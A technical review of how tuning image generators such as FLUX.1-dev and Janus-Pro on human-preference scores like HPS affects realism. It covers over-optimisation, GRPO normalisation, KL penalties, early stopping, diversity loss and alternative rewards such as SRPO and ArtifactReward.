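In the SRPO paper, Shen and colleagues had annotators grade realism separately. They tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1 with several methods and generated pictures for 500 prompts. Three experts trained the ten annotators and settled disagreements. Five annotators graded the pictures for each prompt as excellent, good, pass or fail. For realism, they checked for distorted shapes, wrong lettering, oily surfaces, over-saturated colours, unnatural highlights along edges, and textures that were too simple or even. This grade therefore covers both structural soundness and perceived realism.

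| Version of FLUX.1-dev | HPS-v2.1 | PickScore | Excellent for realism | Excellent for aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.289 | 22.67 | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 22.93 | 8.3% | 9.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 38.9% | 40.5% |

ReFL, DRaFT and DanceGRPO all raised the HPS score. PickScore rose as well, so a developer using it as a check would have thought the pictures had improved. But the share of pictures with excellent realism fell by about a third with ReFL and DanceGRPO, and stayed the same with DRaFT.

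None of the three tuning methods increased the share of images graded excellent for aesthetics, and ReFL's share fell from 9.8% to 6.6%. This suggests that tuning did not trade realism for beauty. The higher HPS score failed to predict these annotators' judgments of either.

The fall in realism from 8.2% to 5.5% is likely real, but not certain. With 500 prompts and five annotators, each method received about 2,500 grades. If all of these were independent, the drop would be 3.8 standard errors, far more than chance would produce. If the five people who graded a picture always agreed, there would effectively be only 500 grades, and the drop would be 1.7 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in eleven. The correct number of standard errors lies between these two. SRPO's gain is too large to be chance on either assumption.

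The exact percentages are hard to interpret because annotators had to lower a picture's grade by one level for each problem that stood out compared with the other pictures. Those included SRPO's pictures, and without them more of the base model's pictures might have been graded excellent. Annotators compared all the methods' pictures with one another, so the comparison between ReFL and the base model is more reliable than either percentage alone. The share of excellent pictures also leaves out the other three grades, so a method could turn many failures into passes and still produce fewer excellent pictures.

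Only a quarter of the prompts came from the benchmark's photo category. The rest were for animation, concept art and paintings, where a good grade for realism can only mean convincing surfaces and no obvious faults. A test with only photo prompts might give a different result.

The researchers who ran this comparison, mostly at Tencent, also invented SRPO. They wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT, which may have worked less well than the originals. For DanceGRPO they used the published settings for FLUX, but FLUX's HPS score rose by only 0.008, compared with 0.068 when DanceGRPO's developers tuned it on HPS alone. The two teams' tuned generators may therefore have been quite different.

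Weak reimplementations are less likely to explain the decline, because the team's own method for passing the score back to the generator, Direct-Align, also produced one. With the ordinary HPS score as its reward, it reduced the share of images rated excellent for realism to 5.9%. SRPO builds on Direct-Align and uses the same reward model, but it rewards the difference between two scores for each image, one with wanted words such as "realistic" added to the prompt and one with unwanted words. Most of the increase from 5.9% to SRPO's 38.9% therefore probably comes from how SRPO uses the score.

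Shen and colleagues also checked whether a better prompt would have been enough. They added words about realism to 200 photo prompts for the base model only. SRPO's pictures, made without those words, still did significantly better, so the tuning had done more than change the generator's default style.

The RealBench results from Ye and colleagues support this, since SRPO's pictures beat photographs about three times as often as the base model's did. Yet SRPO's HPSv2.1 score there was lower than the base model's (29.7 compared with 31.2), so a developer who chose between the two by HPS would have kept the less realistic generator.

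### A weaker generator improves

Hong and colleagues found that tuning on HPS can also increase realism. They tuned Janus-Pro, which builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise, and tested it on the WISE benchmark, whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o scores each picture separately for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics.

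Besides HPS, the team tried an object detector and a model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt. Neither of these tries to predict which picture people prefer. The team also added ArtifactReward, a vision-language model's estimate of the chance that a picture has no unrealistic artifacts. The realism marks were:

| Reward used for tuning | Janus-Pro-1B | Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|
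| None (base model) | 0.355 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.517 |
| Prompt-match checker | 0.475 | 0.580 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.481 | 0.570 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.661 |

Fine-tuning the smaller model with HPS raised realism by 0.097. Fine-tuning with the object detector produced more than half that gain, and the prompt-match checker produced a slightly larger gain than HPS. So most of the improvement may have little to do with human taste. A weak generator often draws objects that are hard to recognise, and any reward that makes them clearer could also make the picture look more real.

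Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the smaller model's realism score to 0.576, a larger gain than HPS alone had produced. Its aesthetics score fell from 0.612 to 0.547, still well above the base model's 0.379. Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to less exaggerated colour.

The smaller model's perception score also rose on a second benchmark, LMM4LMM, from 0.406 to 0.424 with HPS and to 0.446 with both HPS and ArtifactReward. This score combines authenticity with clarity and aesthetics, so it is weaker evidence about realism than the WISE result.

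### Why do the results conflict?

Perhaps a preference score helps only when the base model is weak. The best evidence is the comparison between the two sizes of Janus-Pro, which used the same reward, benchmark and judge. Tuning on HPS raised realism for the smaller, weaker model and lowered it for the larger one. Their scores started 0.19 apart and ended at 0.452 and 0.475. When the reward was the object detector or the prompt-match checker instead, the larger model stayed more than 0.1 ahead.

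They would end up close together if HPS pulls every generator toward the same vivid look, which may be more realistic than a weak generator's pictures and less realistic than a strong one's. FLUX.1-dev is a strong generator, so its decline in the human test would also fit this explanation. But the evidence comes from two sizes of one model and is reported without margins of error.

The type of judge could also matter, since people graded FLUX and GPT-4o graded Janus-Pro. That can't explain why GPT-4o saw a gain for one size of Janus-Pro and a loss for the other. It may explain some of the disagreement about FLUX, which Ye and colleagues also tuned on preference scores:

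| Reward used to tune FLUX.1-dev | Wins against photographs | GPT-5's mark for single pictures | Effort detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.6% | 43.0 | 14.9 |
| PickScore | 23.0% | 45.2 | 12.8 |
| HPSv2.1 | 19.1% | 39.0 | 11.5 |

After the generator was tuned on HPSv2.1, GPT-5 chose its pictures over photographs more often, but gave them lower marks when it saw them one at a time. So even with the same generator, reward and AI judge, the answer depends on whether the pictures are compared with photographs or judged alone. Pictures from both tuned versions were also easier to identify as generated using Effort, a detector that was not used in the training.

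This may have happened because good light and composition influence GPT-5 more when it chooses between two pictures than when it inspects one for artifacts. Some of RealBench's photographs also come from photography sites, so a generator with a more professional look may compete better with them. Ye and colleagues saw little improvement when they looked at the pictures. They write that PickScore and HPSv2.1 pushed the generator toward cartoonish or artistic styles and that portraits still had oily textures.

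The PickScore and HPS versions may also have trained on real photographs before reinforcement learning, as RealGen, the team's own model, did. If so, some of their gain over the base model came from those photographs. The rise from 12.6% to 19.1% is therefore weak evidence that HPS itself made FLUX more realistic.

The tests may also have measured different kinds of realism. Shen and colleagues told their annotators to mark down oily surfaces and saturated colours, which HPS tends to encourage. In the Janus-Pro experiments, GPT-4o's realism mark for the smaller model rose, although Hong and colleagues found no meaningful rise in its ArtifactReward score during HPS training. The pictures could have looked more realistic because they became clearer and more recognisable, even if they still had duplicated limbs and merged objects.

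The strength of the base model has the clearest support of these explanations, because it was the main difference between the two Janus-Pro experiments. It can't explain the disagreement over FLUX, where both teams started from the same model. The more likely causes there are the question the judge was asked and the possible extra training on photographs.

### What laboratories and newer studies report

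Few studies give separate figures for realism before and after preference tuning. Shen et al., Hong et al. and Ye et al. do, but only Shen et al. had people rate realism itself. Other papers often describe their tuned images as more realistic without any human ratings of realism.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, tuned FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on pairs labelled by HPSv2.1. They report better photorealism, but their ten-person user study didn't ask about it. The tuned FLUX got 56% for overall preference, 72% for visual appeal and 52% for prompt match, and visual appeal is easy to confuse with realism. The paper also presents sharper backgrounds as an improvement, because FLUX tends to blur them. But many real photographs have blurred backgrounds, so a sharper one isn't necessarily more realistic.

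*Z-Image* (2025) reports that the final training stage of its generator, which uses human feedback, "further enhances photorealism", and illustrates this with pictures from before and after. The reward model scores how AI-generated a picture looks, as well as its aesthetics and how well it follows instructions. If the pictures did become more realistic, much of the improvement may come from the extra score for how AI-generated they look.

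*LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) includes human ratings of realism, defined as how hard it is to tell a picture from a photograph. On 400 prompts, LongCat-Image scored higher than Qwen-Image for realism and slightly higher than Seedream 4.0, a commercial generator. It scored a little lower than Qwen-Image for aesthetics, so the raters evidently distinguished between the two qualities. But the generators come from different companies and also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show how much preference tuning contributed.

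*SeFi-Image* (2026) compares the same 5-billion-parameter generator with and without reinforcement learning on six benchmarks, but the results concern prompt following, lettering, reasoning, style and diversity, not naturalness. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on long texts rose from 96.7% to 97.8%, and one measure of diversity rose from 0.197 to 0.207 for English prompts. The increase in diversity is an exception to the usual concern that tuning makes pictures more alike. It doesn't show that the pictures match the distribution of real photographs better, because a set can become more varied without becoming more realistic.

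*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) trains generators on real images to correct flaws that remain after preference tuning, without needing people to label preference pairs. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced more realistic pictures when it received this training after Diffusion-DPO. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium produced more believable light and more natural colours with this training than with Flow-GRPO. Both findings come from looking at sample pictures, so they suggest what preference tuning may lack but don't measure it.

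The most favourable figures from a laboratory come from Xu and colleagues on the Qwen team, who compared Qwen-Image-2.0's Arena ratings before and after reinforcement learning. Its overall rating rose by 78 points, from 1115 to 1193, and its photorealism rating rose by 91. A 91-point lead means that the tuned version should beat the base model in about 63% of comparisons. However, Arena sorts votes into categories by the kind of picture the user requested. A high photorealism rating therefore means that voters liked the model's pictures when they asked for something photographic, but they may have liked them for reasons other than realism.

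The team also used Qwen-Image-Bench, where an AI judge trained on ratings from 80 professional artists gives separate marks out of 100:

| Quality judged | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world fidelity | 47.5 | 51.8 | +4.3 |
| Image quality | 52.3 | 54.4 | +2.1 |
| Prompt match | 57.6 | 59.3 | +1.6 |
| Aesthetics | 57.1 | 58.7 | +1.6 |
| Creative generation | 58.2 | 64.9 | +6.7 |

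Fidelity improved more than aesthetics here, whereas the reverse happened when the larger Janus-Pro was fine-tuned with HPS. The base model was already strong, with an overall score close to that of FLUX.2 Max, so fine-tuning can apparently improve even a strong generator.

The reward probably explains much of the difference. Annotators gave several marks, including one for fidelity, which covered correct structure, physical consistency and the absence of AI artifacts such as unnatural smoothing. Through the fidelity marks and the portrait reward, the generator learned from people's judgments of realism, whereas HPS learned from choices in which realism was at most one consideration. The before-and-after figures also reflect careful prompt selection, different reward weights for different kinds of picture, and a final stage that merged the image generator with an editing model. They therefore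 can't show how much of the gain came from the fidelity marks.

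## Why can the score keep rising while the images get worse?

A reward model learns from a fixed collection of pictures, while the generator it trains keeps changing. Many of the training pictures for ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 came from generators much weaker than FLUX, and Shen and colleagues name outdated training pictures as one source of reward hacking. Tuning widens the gap by pushing the generator toward whatever scores highest, and after enough steps its pictures no longer resemble any that the raters compared. Nobody has checked the score on such pictures, so a high value may mean nothing. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality over-optimisation.

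An invented example shows how this can happen even with an excellent reward model. Suppose that only the strength of the colours changes. Call it $s$, with 0 for the base model's average, and suppose that people's liking changes by $2s-s^2$, so a little more colour helps and too much hurts. The raters compared only pictures with $s$ between −0.5 and 0.5, where stronger colour was always better, and the reward model learned the straight line $2s$:

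| Colour strength | Score | People's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |

This reward model correctly ranks every pair in the raters' range, so testing it on new pairs from that range would not reveal the problem. Yet the score peaks at a colour strength of 2, where people like the pictures no more than the untuned ones.

The score and human judgement of the images typically rise together at first. Human judgement then levels off and eventually falls, while the score keeps rising. Ban and colleagues saw this sequence when they tuned FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone.

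### Tiny differences, full-sized updates

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on 5,000 prompts, generating eight images per prompt at each step. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but the images suddenly became severely over-saturated around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted more slowly toward an unnaturally dark style. The team identified both declines by looking at samples, without collecting human ratings during training.

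Other preference scores did not reveal the decline in image quality in the HPSv2 model that the team evaluated. Compared with the base model, its PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.62 and its ImageReward score from 1.27 to 1.34. But it did worse on tests of how well images match their prompts. Its GenEval score fell from 62.9 to 59.3, and its UniGenBench score for following a requested style fell from 83.9 to 75.2.

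Wang and colleagues blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Suppose four pictures for a prompt score 0.2890, 0.2891, 0.2892 and 0.2893. Their mean is 0.28915 and their standard deviation is about 0.00011, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 are spread a thousand times wider but give the same advantages. The closer the scores are, the more GRPO magnifies the differences between them. The team calls this an "illusory advantage". HPSv2 usually gives pictures in a group closer scores than UnifiedReward does, which is consistent with the earlier collapse under HPSv2.

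Random errors in such small differences vary in direction from group to group and should largely cancel out, but a consistent bias does not. If slightly stronger colour reliably adds 0.0001 to the score, and the pictures in a group are otherwise about equal, GRPO trains the model toward stronger colour as strongly as it would train it away from a missing arm.

Pref-GRPO replaces the score with a win rate. A reward model compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

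$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

Here $G$ is the number of pictures, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues argue that using win rates helps because they spread between 0 and 1, far more widely than HPSv2 scores. But Pref-GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the extra spread. Four pictures in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

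Win rates do change the advantages in less regular groups. If the top picture scores 0.2950 instead of 0.2893, ordinary GRPO raises its advantage to 1.73, while its win rate still gives it 1.34. In a group of eight, one extreme score can produce an advantage of up to 2.65, but a clear ranking by win rate never gives more than 1.53. If a trick earns a picture an unusually high score, that picture therefore has less influence on the update. Inconsistent comparisons can also cancel out. If the reward model ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, each picture gets one win from these comparisons, so the update doesn't favour any of them.

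A separate experiment suggests that the reward format matters. The team kept UnifiedReward but converted its scores into win rates, and the drift toward dark pictures became much weaker. GenEval rose from 67.3 to 68.1 and PickScore from 22.88 to 22.91. The full method, which uses a reward model designed to compare two pictures, reached 70.5 on GenEval and 23.02 on PickScore. For a group of eight pictures, it needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, which increased the time for computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step. For groups of 16, the time rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

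These quality results come from samples and automatic scores, so they don't show that people would find the images more natural. GRPO's normalisation can't be the only cause of over-optimisation, because ReFL and DRaFT can also produce over-processed images even though they don't normalise scores within a group.

### What happens to the other scores during training?

Hong and colleagues tracked eight scores while they tuned Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps. Each reward raised the measures closest to it, often at the expense of others:

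| Reward used for the 1B model | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Object detection, prompt match |
| Object detector | Object detection | HPS, Aesthetic Score, technical image quality |
| Prompt-match checker | Prompt match | HPS, Aesthetic Score, technical image quality |

The reward doesn't always keep rising during training. The published curves for HPS stop at step 1,200 because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards. PickScore and UnifiedReward, which the team did not train on, showed no consistent upward trend, whichever reward the team used for training. The larger Janus-Pro followed broadly similar patterns.

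The HPS reward led to vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colour, while the detector and the checker led to simpler scenes with the requested objects in the centre. Under every reward, the team found faults such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Combining HPS with the object detector gave steadier, more moderate gains across the scores, but the pictures remained over-saturated because most of the training still went into raising HPS. The combination also missed many faults, since adding two rewards together can't penalize a fault, such as a duplicated limb, if neither reward responds to it. On the 202 pairs of clean and faulty pictures, HPS was close to guessing, the detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, and the prompt-match checker did so in 149.

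### Does it matter which denoising steps are trained?

Early denoising steps determine the layout of an image, and late ones determine much of its colour and texture. ReFL and DRaFT train mainly on the late steps, where the image generator can most directly produce the surfaces and colours that a reward model scores highly.

Shen and colleagues tested this with Direct-Align, their method for training on any step. It adds known noise to a finished picture, lets the generator remove a small part of it, and removes the rest by calculation. The result is clear enough to score even at an early step. They trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore in three ways, using only the first quarter of the noise levels, only the last quarter, or all of them. For each of 200 prompts, annotators marked which of the three pictures looked most over-processed, meaning too saturated, too smooth or short of detail.

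When annotators had to pick the worst of three pictures, they most often chose the one from late-step training. Pictures from training on all the steps also received a considerable share of the votes, and those from early-step training received the fewest. Because the annotators had to choose one picture each time, the result ranks the training ranges but doesn't show how many pictures were over-processed. Early-step training may also simply change texture less, for better or worse.

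Avoiding late steps doesn't fully solve the problem either. The usual version of Direct-Align gives those steps less weight, but when it used the ordinary HPS score, annotators rated fewer of its images excellent for realism than of the base model's.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits how far the generator moves from the base model, but the reward still sets the direction. In the colour example, suppose colour strength in the base model's pictures follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25. The formula for the ideal penalised generator gives an average colour strength of $0.125/\beta$. With $\beta=0.125$, the average is 1, where people like the pictures best. With $\beta=0.0625$, it is 2, and the whole improvement over the base model has disappeared. A developer can't use the score to choose $\beta$, because the score is higher at a colour strength of 2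 than at 1.

The penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones, and it requires the program to run the base model alongside the new one during training.

Evidence on the benefits of the KL penalty is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that it preserved variety, while Xue and colleagues left it out. Shen and colleagues write that GRPO often needs the penalty to prevent over-optimisation. None of this shows how much the penalty helps individual images look realistic.

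Early stopping is cheaper, since it only requires saving the generator at intervals and keeping the best version. But somebody has to notice when the pictures start to get worse. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, looked for a statistical warning sign. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four rewards: CLIP, HPS, and the team's earlier ICT and HP scores, which measure how much of the prompt a picture contains and how appealing it is. For one prompt, they generated 50 pictures at each stage. Human experts judged that reward hacking caused by HPS began at step 200:

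| Training step | Average HPS | Average CLIP | Average ICT | KL divergence of HPS scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.256 | 0.288 | 0.784 | 9.2 |
| 200 | 0.253 | 0.267 | 0.833 | 20.0 |
| 300 | 0.245 | 0.220 | 0.873 | 5.3 |
| 400 | 0.230 | 0.192 | 0.858 | 13.1 |
| 500 | 0.224 | 0.159 | 0.866 | 19.6 |

The last column compares the spread of HPS scores with a reference distribution, which is different from a KL penalty on the generator. This measure jumped at step 200, but it also jumped for the other three rewards and had dropped again by step 300, so it couldn't show that HPS was the cause. The experts blamed HPS for the decline, but the HPS score fell throughout, so a rising score doesn't accompany falling quality for every prompt. The steady fall in CLIP might have been a warning here, but average scores also differed widely between prompts, and each training step uses new prompts.

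The team instead had GPT-4o inspect samples every 100 steps, using examples of how each reward tends to spoil pictures. On 200 test cases, its judgments matched those of human experts 90.5% of the time, and each inspection cost about 1.5 cents. In the main run, this method removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, so no single stopping point would have suited both rewards. After each removal, training went back to the previous saved version.

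### Lower learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the generator. Lowering it should postpone over-optimisation, but it also postpones the improvement. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, show how hard the balance can be with direct preference optimization. They trained FLUX.1-dev on 186,000 preference pairs at two learning rates, then added a safeguard at the higher rate:

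| Training | HPSv2 | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.289 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Learning rate of 0.00001 | 0.247 | −0.78 | 0.23 |
| Learning rate of 0.0000001 | 0.288 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Learning rate of 0.00001 with the safeguard | 0.299 | 1.11 | 0.71 |

The generator collapsed at the higher rate and barely changed at the lower one, which was 100 times smaller. A rate in between might have worked better. The collapse shows that direct preference optimization's built-in link to the base model doesn't guarantee stability.

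Here every score fell, so a developer would easily have noticed the failure. The training loss is a poorer guide than the scores, because it can fall while the network gets worse at denoising both pictures in a pair. Fu and colleagues saw this in Stable Diffusion 1.5. After longer training, HPSv2 and PickScore levelled off or declined, and samples developed saturated colours and texture faults.

The safeguard weakens the push away from the rejected picture whenever it would harm the preferred one. Let $g^w$ and $g^l$ be the gradients of the network's error on the preferred and rejected pictures. An update of size $\eta$ changes the error on the preferred picture by approximately

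$$-\eta\big(\lVert g^w\rVert^2-\lambda\,g^w\!\cdot g^l\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the rejected picture. If $g^l$ points the same way as $g^w$ and is twice as long, full weight ($\lambda=1$) makes this change positive, so the error on the preferred picture grows. A weight of 0.5 keeps the error the same, and anything lower reduces it. Fu and colleagues therefore set

$$\lambda = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\lVert g^w\rVert^2}{g^w\!\cdot g^l}$$

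with an upper limit of 1, and full weight when the two gradients don't conflict. The margin $\mu$ makes up for approximations in the calculation. On FLUX they chose 0.99, which reduced the weight on rejected pictures to about 0.1. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard added only one second to a training step of about three minutes.

All these results are automatic scores. The safeguard prevents one way of damaging the generator, but if raters preferred glossy pictures, it would also make training toward glossiness more stable.

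### Several rewards at once

Combining several rewards should help when exploiting one lowers the score on another, and the evidence partly supports this. When Wang and colleagues added CLIP to HPSv2, GenEval rose from 59.3 to 64.9, slightly above the base model, but some reward hacking remained visible. Hong and colleagues also tested T2I-R1, which combines HPS with the object detector, the prompt-match checker and a model that answers questions about pictures. On the larger Janus-Pro, GPT-4o rated the realism of T2I-R1's images at 0.593, above the base model's but close to the 0.580 for the prompt-match checker alone, so much of the benefit may have come from giving HPS less influence.

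Shen and colleagues object that mixing scores only trades one bias against another. CLIP tends toward underexposed pictures and HPSv2.1 toward saturated ones, and a particular weighting may balance the two without making either reward more accurate. Finding that weighting takes work because four rewards with five possible weights each give 625 settings, although some differ only in overall scale.

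Ba and colleagues add that the highest score a good picture can reach depends on the prompt. They describe earlier methods as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=C-\sum_k w_kR_k(x)$$

where $R_k$ is a reward, $w_k$ its weight and $C$ a target that all prompts share. If a prompt's best acceptable pictures can't reach $C$, training continues to push the score up by making unacceptable ones. The argument puts too much weight on $C$, which disappears when the program calculates the gradient. Any other value would give the same update. The underlying problem is that this loss never tells training to stop once a prompt's pictures are as good as they can reasonably get.

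The method sets separate targets for each prompt. The generator first makes 50 pictures for the prompt, and a program keeps those on the Pareto front, which are the pictures that no other picture matches or beats on every reward while scoring higher on at least one. During training, optimal transport matches the scores of new pictures to scores on the front to minimize the total squared distance, and the update moves the new scores toward their matches. Once GPT-4o has removed the rewards that cause visible damage, the targets come from the generator's newest pictures and can rise again.

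The researchers counted how often a tuned picture beat the base model's on all four scores, and how often it lost on all four. Ten annotators also compared the full method with each alternative for prompt match and visual appeal:

| Training | Better on all four | Worse on all four | Full method preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 76.3% |
| HPS alone | 8.0% | 3.1% | 74.2% |
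| HP alone | 13.7% | 4.1% | 61.3% |
| Weighted mix of all four | 13.4% | 2.6% | 79.6% |
| Weighted mix with a target for each prompt | 13.7% | 3.5% | 73.1% |
| Full method | 17.1% | 2.4% | – |

The weighted mix in the table beat the base model on all four scores slightly less often than HP alone did. Adding a target for each prompt barely changed that rate, so the different limits probably explain only part of the problem. Even with the full method, only about one picture in six improved on every score.

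The human results favour the full method, although they don't measure realism. The study used 300 prompts, but all the percentages are whole multiples of 1/93, so they may be based on as few as 93 comparisons. The difference between 76.3% and 79.6% would then be three votes.

Ba and colleagues also argue that reward models that predict human preference poorly lead to hacking sooner. HPS and CLIP were right on 72.9% and 60.3% of test pairs, compared with 87.6% for ICT and 88.5% for HP, and GPT-4o removed only the first two. But CLIP lasted longer than HPS despite being less accurate, and some of the test pairs came from the dataset the team had built for ICT and HP. Four reward models are also too few to establish a general rule.

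### Policy gradients instead of reward gradients

Zhang and colleagues suspect that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they use the reward model's gradient. Policy-gradient methods such as DDPO and GRPO use only its score. In their test, people did prefer the images made with policy gradients to those from ReFL. They also trained on captioned images with the generator's original loss to limit over-optimisation. ReFL also includes such a loss, so adding one doesn't reliably prevent the problem.

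Later results weaken the case for policy gradients. The collapse near step 160 happened with Flow-GRPO, which never uses the reward model's gradient. In Shen and colleagues' human test, DanceGRPO did no better on realism than ReFL. Policy gradients may often only delay the problem. Shen and colleagues saw visible changes within 30 steps with reward gradients on FLUX, compared with more than 100 for GRPO.

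The extra computation can be considerable. In that test, DanceGRPO took 480 GPU-hours, compared with 16 for ReFL and 24 for DRaFT. Zhang and colleagues report a smaller difference. Their method took 12.1 hours of training, while ReFL took 6.9 and DRaFT took 8.4.

### Loss of diversity

A generator can also lose variety while each picture still looks good. Suppose the base model makes ten kinds of picture equally often for a prompt, and their scores rise in steps of 0.05 from one kind to the next. With $\beta=0.1$, ideal tuning leaves about as much variety as four equally common kinds. With $\beta=0.02$, one kind makes up more than 90% of the pictures.

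Zhang and colleagues measured one form of this loss. A classifier sorted the people in generated pictures into four skin tones, and the researchers calculated how far the shares $p_a$ were from equal:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{4}\left(p_a-\tfrac14\right)^2}$$

This measure is 0 if the four skin tones have equal shares and 0.87 if everyone has the same tone. Tuning Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward raised it from 0.567 to 0.659. It would rise by the same amount if the most common tone went from 74% to 82% of the people and the other three shared the rest equally. A representative set of photographs would not necessarily have equal shares, but the generator already showed too little variety, and it showed even less after tuning.

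Bhatnagar found that general variety fell after tuning on a reward for correct objects, but *SeFi-Image* reports that it rose slightly after reinforcement learning.

With GRPO, losing variety may also speed up over-optimisation. As the images in a group become more alike, their scores are likely to move closer together. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those scores, so a smaller spread magnifies the remaining differences.

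A reward for variety has to be calculated from several pictures at once. Zhang and colleagues used 16 pictures per prompt and gave the highest reward when each skin tone appeared four times. Training on that reward alone reduced the skin-tone imbalance to 0.479 but lowered the ImageReward score from 0.273 to 0.093. When they trained on ImageReward, skin-tone variety and object detection together, the imbalance was 0.499 and the ImageReward score was 0.701, compared with 0.783 after training on ImageReward alone. The combined training therefore kept most of the gain in ImageReward score, but the variety reward covers only what its classifier measures, so the people could still all be standing beside the same window.

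## Can a reward be built that tracks naturalness?

Tuning can raise a preference score without making pictures more natural, so researchers have tried four ways to get a better reward. They narrow what an existing preference score measures, penalise faults, add real photographs to training, or change whose preferences are used.

### Asking an existing score a narrower question

SRPO, which raised the share of FLUX.1-dev's pictures with excellent realism from 8% to 39%, rewards the difference between a picture's scores with wanted words, such as "realistic", and with unwanted words added to the prompt:

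$$r = v\cdot t_1 - v\cdot t_2 = v\cdot(t_1-t_2)$$

Here $v$ is the list of numbers for the picture, $t_1$ is the list for the prompt with the wanted words, and $t_2$ is the list for the prompt with the unwanted words. The subtraction removes the part of an HPSv2 or PickScore score that is the same for every prompt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that HPS scores a plain snapshot 0.27 with the wanted words and 0.24 with the unwanted ones, and a glossy picture 0.30 and 0.29. Training on the ordinary score would favour the glossy picture. SRPO favours the snapshot because the difference between the snapshot's two scores is 0.03, compared with 0.01 for the glossy picture.

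The subtraction also removes much of the reward for prompt match, because both versions contain the original prompt. Shen and colleagues give an alternative with a weight $k$:

$$r = (1-k)\,v\cdot t_2 + k\,v\cdot t_1 = v\cdot t_1 + (k-1)\,v\cdot(t_1-t_2)$$

With $k$ above 1, this is the score for the prompt with the wanted words plus the weighted difference. This restores the reward for prompt match, but also the general biases. In the published test, prompt match fell only slightly under SRPO, from a GenEval score of 0.678 to 0.665, compared with 0.585 for DanceGRPO.

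The choice of denoising steps also affects naturalness. When Shen and colleagues left out the early steps, pictures became less realistic and more prone to over-saturation. When they gave the late steps full weight, colours were also too strong and textures looked unnatural. Their full method uses the wanted words to guide a step that removes noise and the unwanted words to guide one that adds noise, so the reward and the penalty can act at different noise levels. Using the plain difference between reward and penalty at a single step gave slightly less realism and texture.

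The team also used the difference as a measurement, with "Realistic photo" and "CG Render" as the added words. DanceGRPO raised the ordinary HPS score but lowered the difference from 0.463 to 0.414, so a developer tracking it would have seen that the pictures were moving toward computer renders. Across the base model and its five tuned versions, the rank correlation with people's realism grades is −0.72 for ordinary HPS and 0.60 for the difference. Without SRPO, which trained on such a difference, the correlations are −0.6 and 0.3. Six versions are too few for a firm conclusion, and the difference was clearly wrong about ReFL, where it rose slightly although people graded fewer pictures excellent.

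Shen and colleagues saw more realism and detail in sample pictures with each of HPSv2.1, PickScore and plain CLIP, but CLIP helped less. They attribute this to CLIP's lack of training on human preferences. If they are right, a network does learn something useful about realism from rankings, but the ordinary score mixes it with other preferences.

SRPO depends on what the reward model has learned to associate with the chosen words. Words that appeared often in its training prompts worked better than rare ones. "Painting", the most frequent, gave the best results, while "Cyberpunk" produced grid-like artifacts. "Realistic" is common enough, but people also use it in prompts for digital art, so the reward model may partly associate it with polished illustration. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some added words may push training in an unintended direction.

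### Penalising faults

ArtifactReward, the score that Hong and colleagues add to other rewards, asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no", relative to the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the picture scores 0.75. The model is Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, and the team left its parameters unchanged. Instead, they used about 200 generated images, each with a label for whether it contained artifacts, to improve the question:

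1. Ask the current question about the labelled images and collect the wrong answers.
2. Have a language model work out what went wrong and rewrite the question.
3. Test each new question by how much probability the vision-language model gives to the correct labels.
4. Keep the best questions and repeat.

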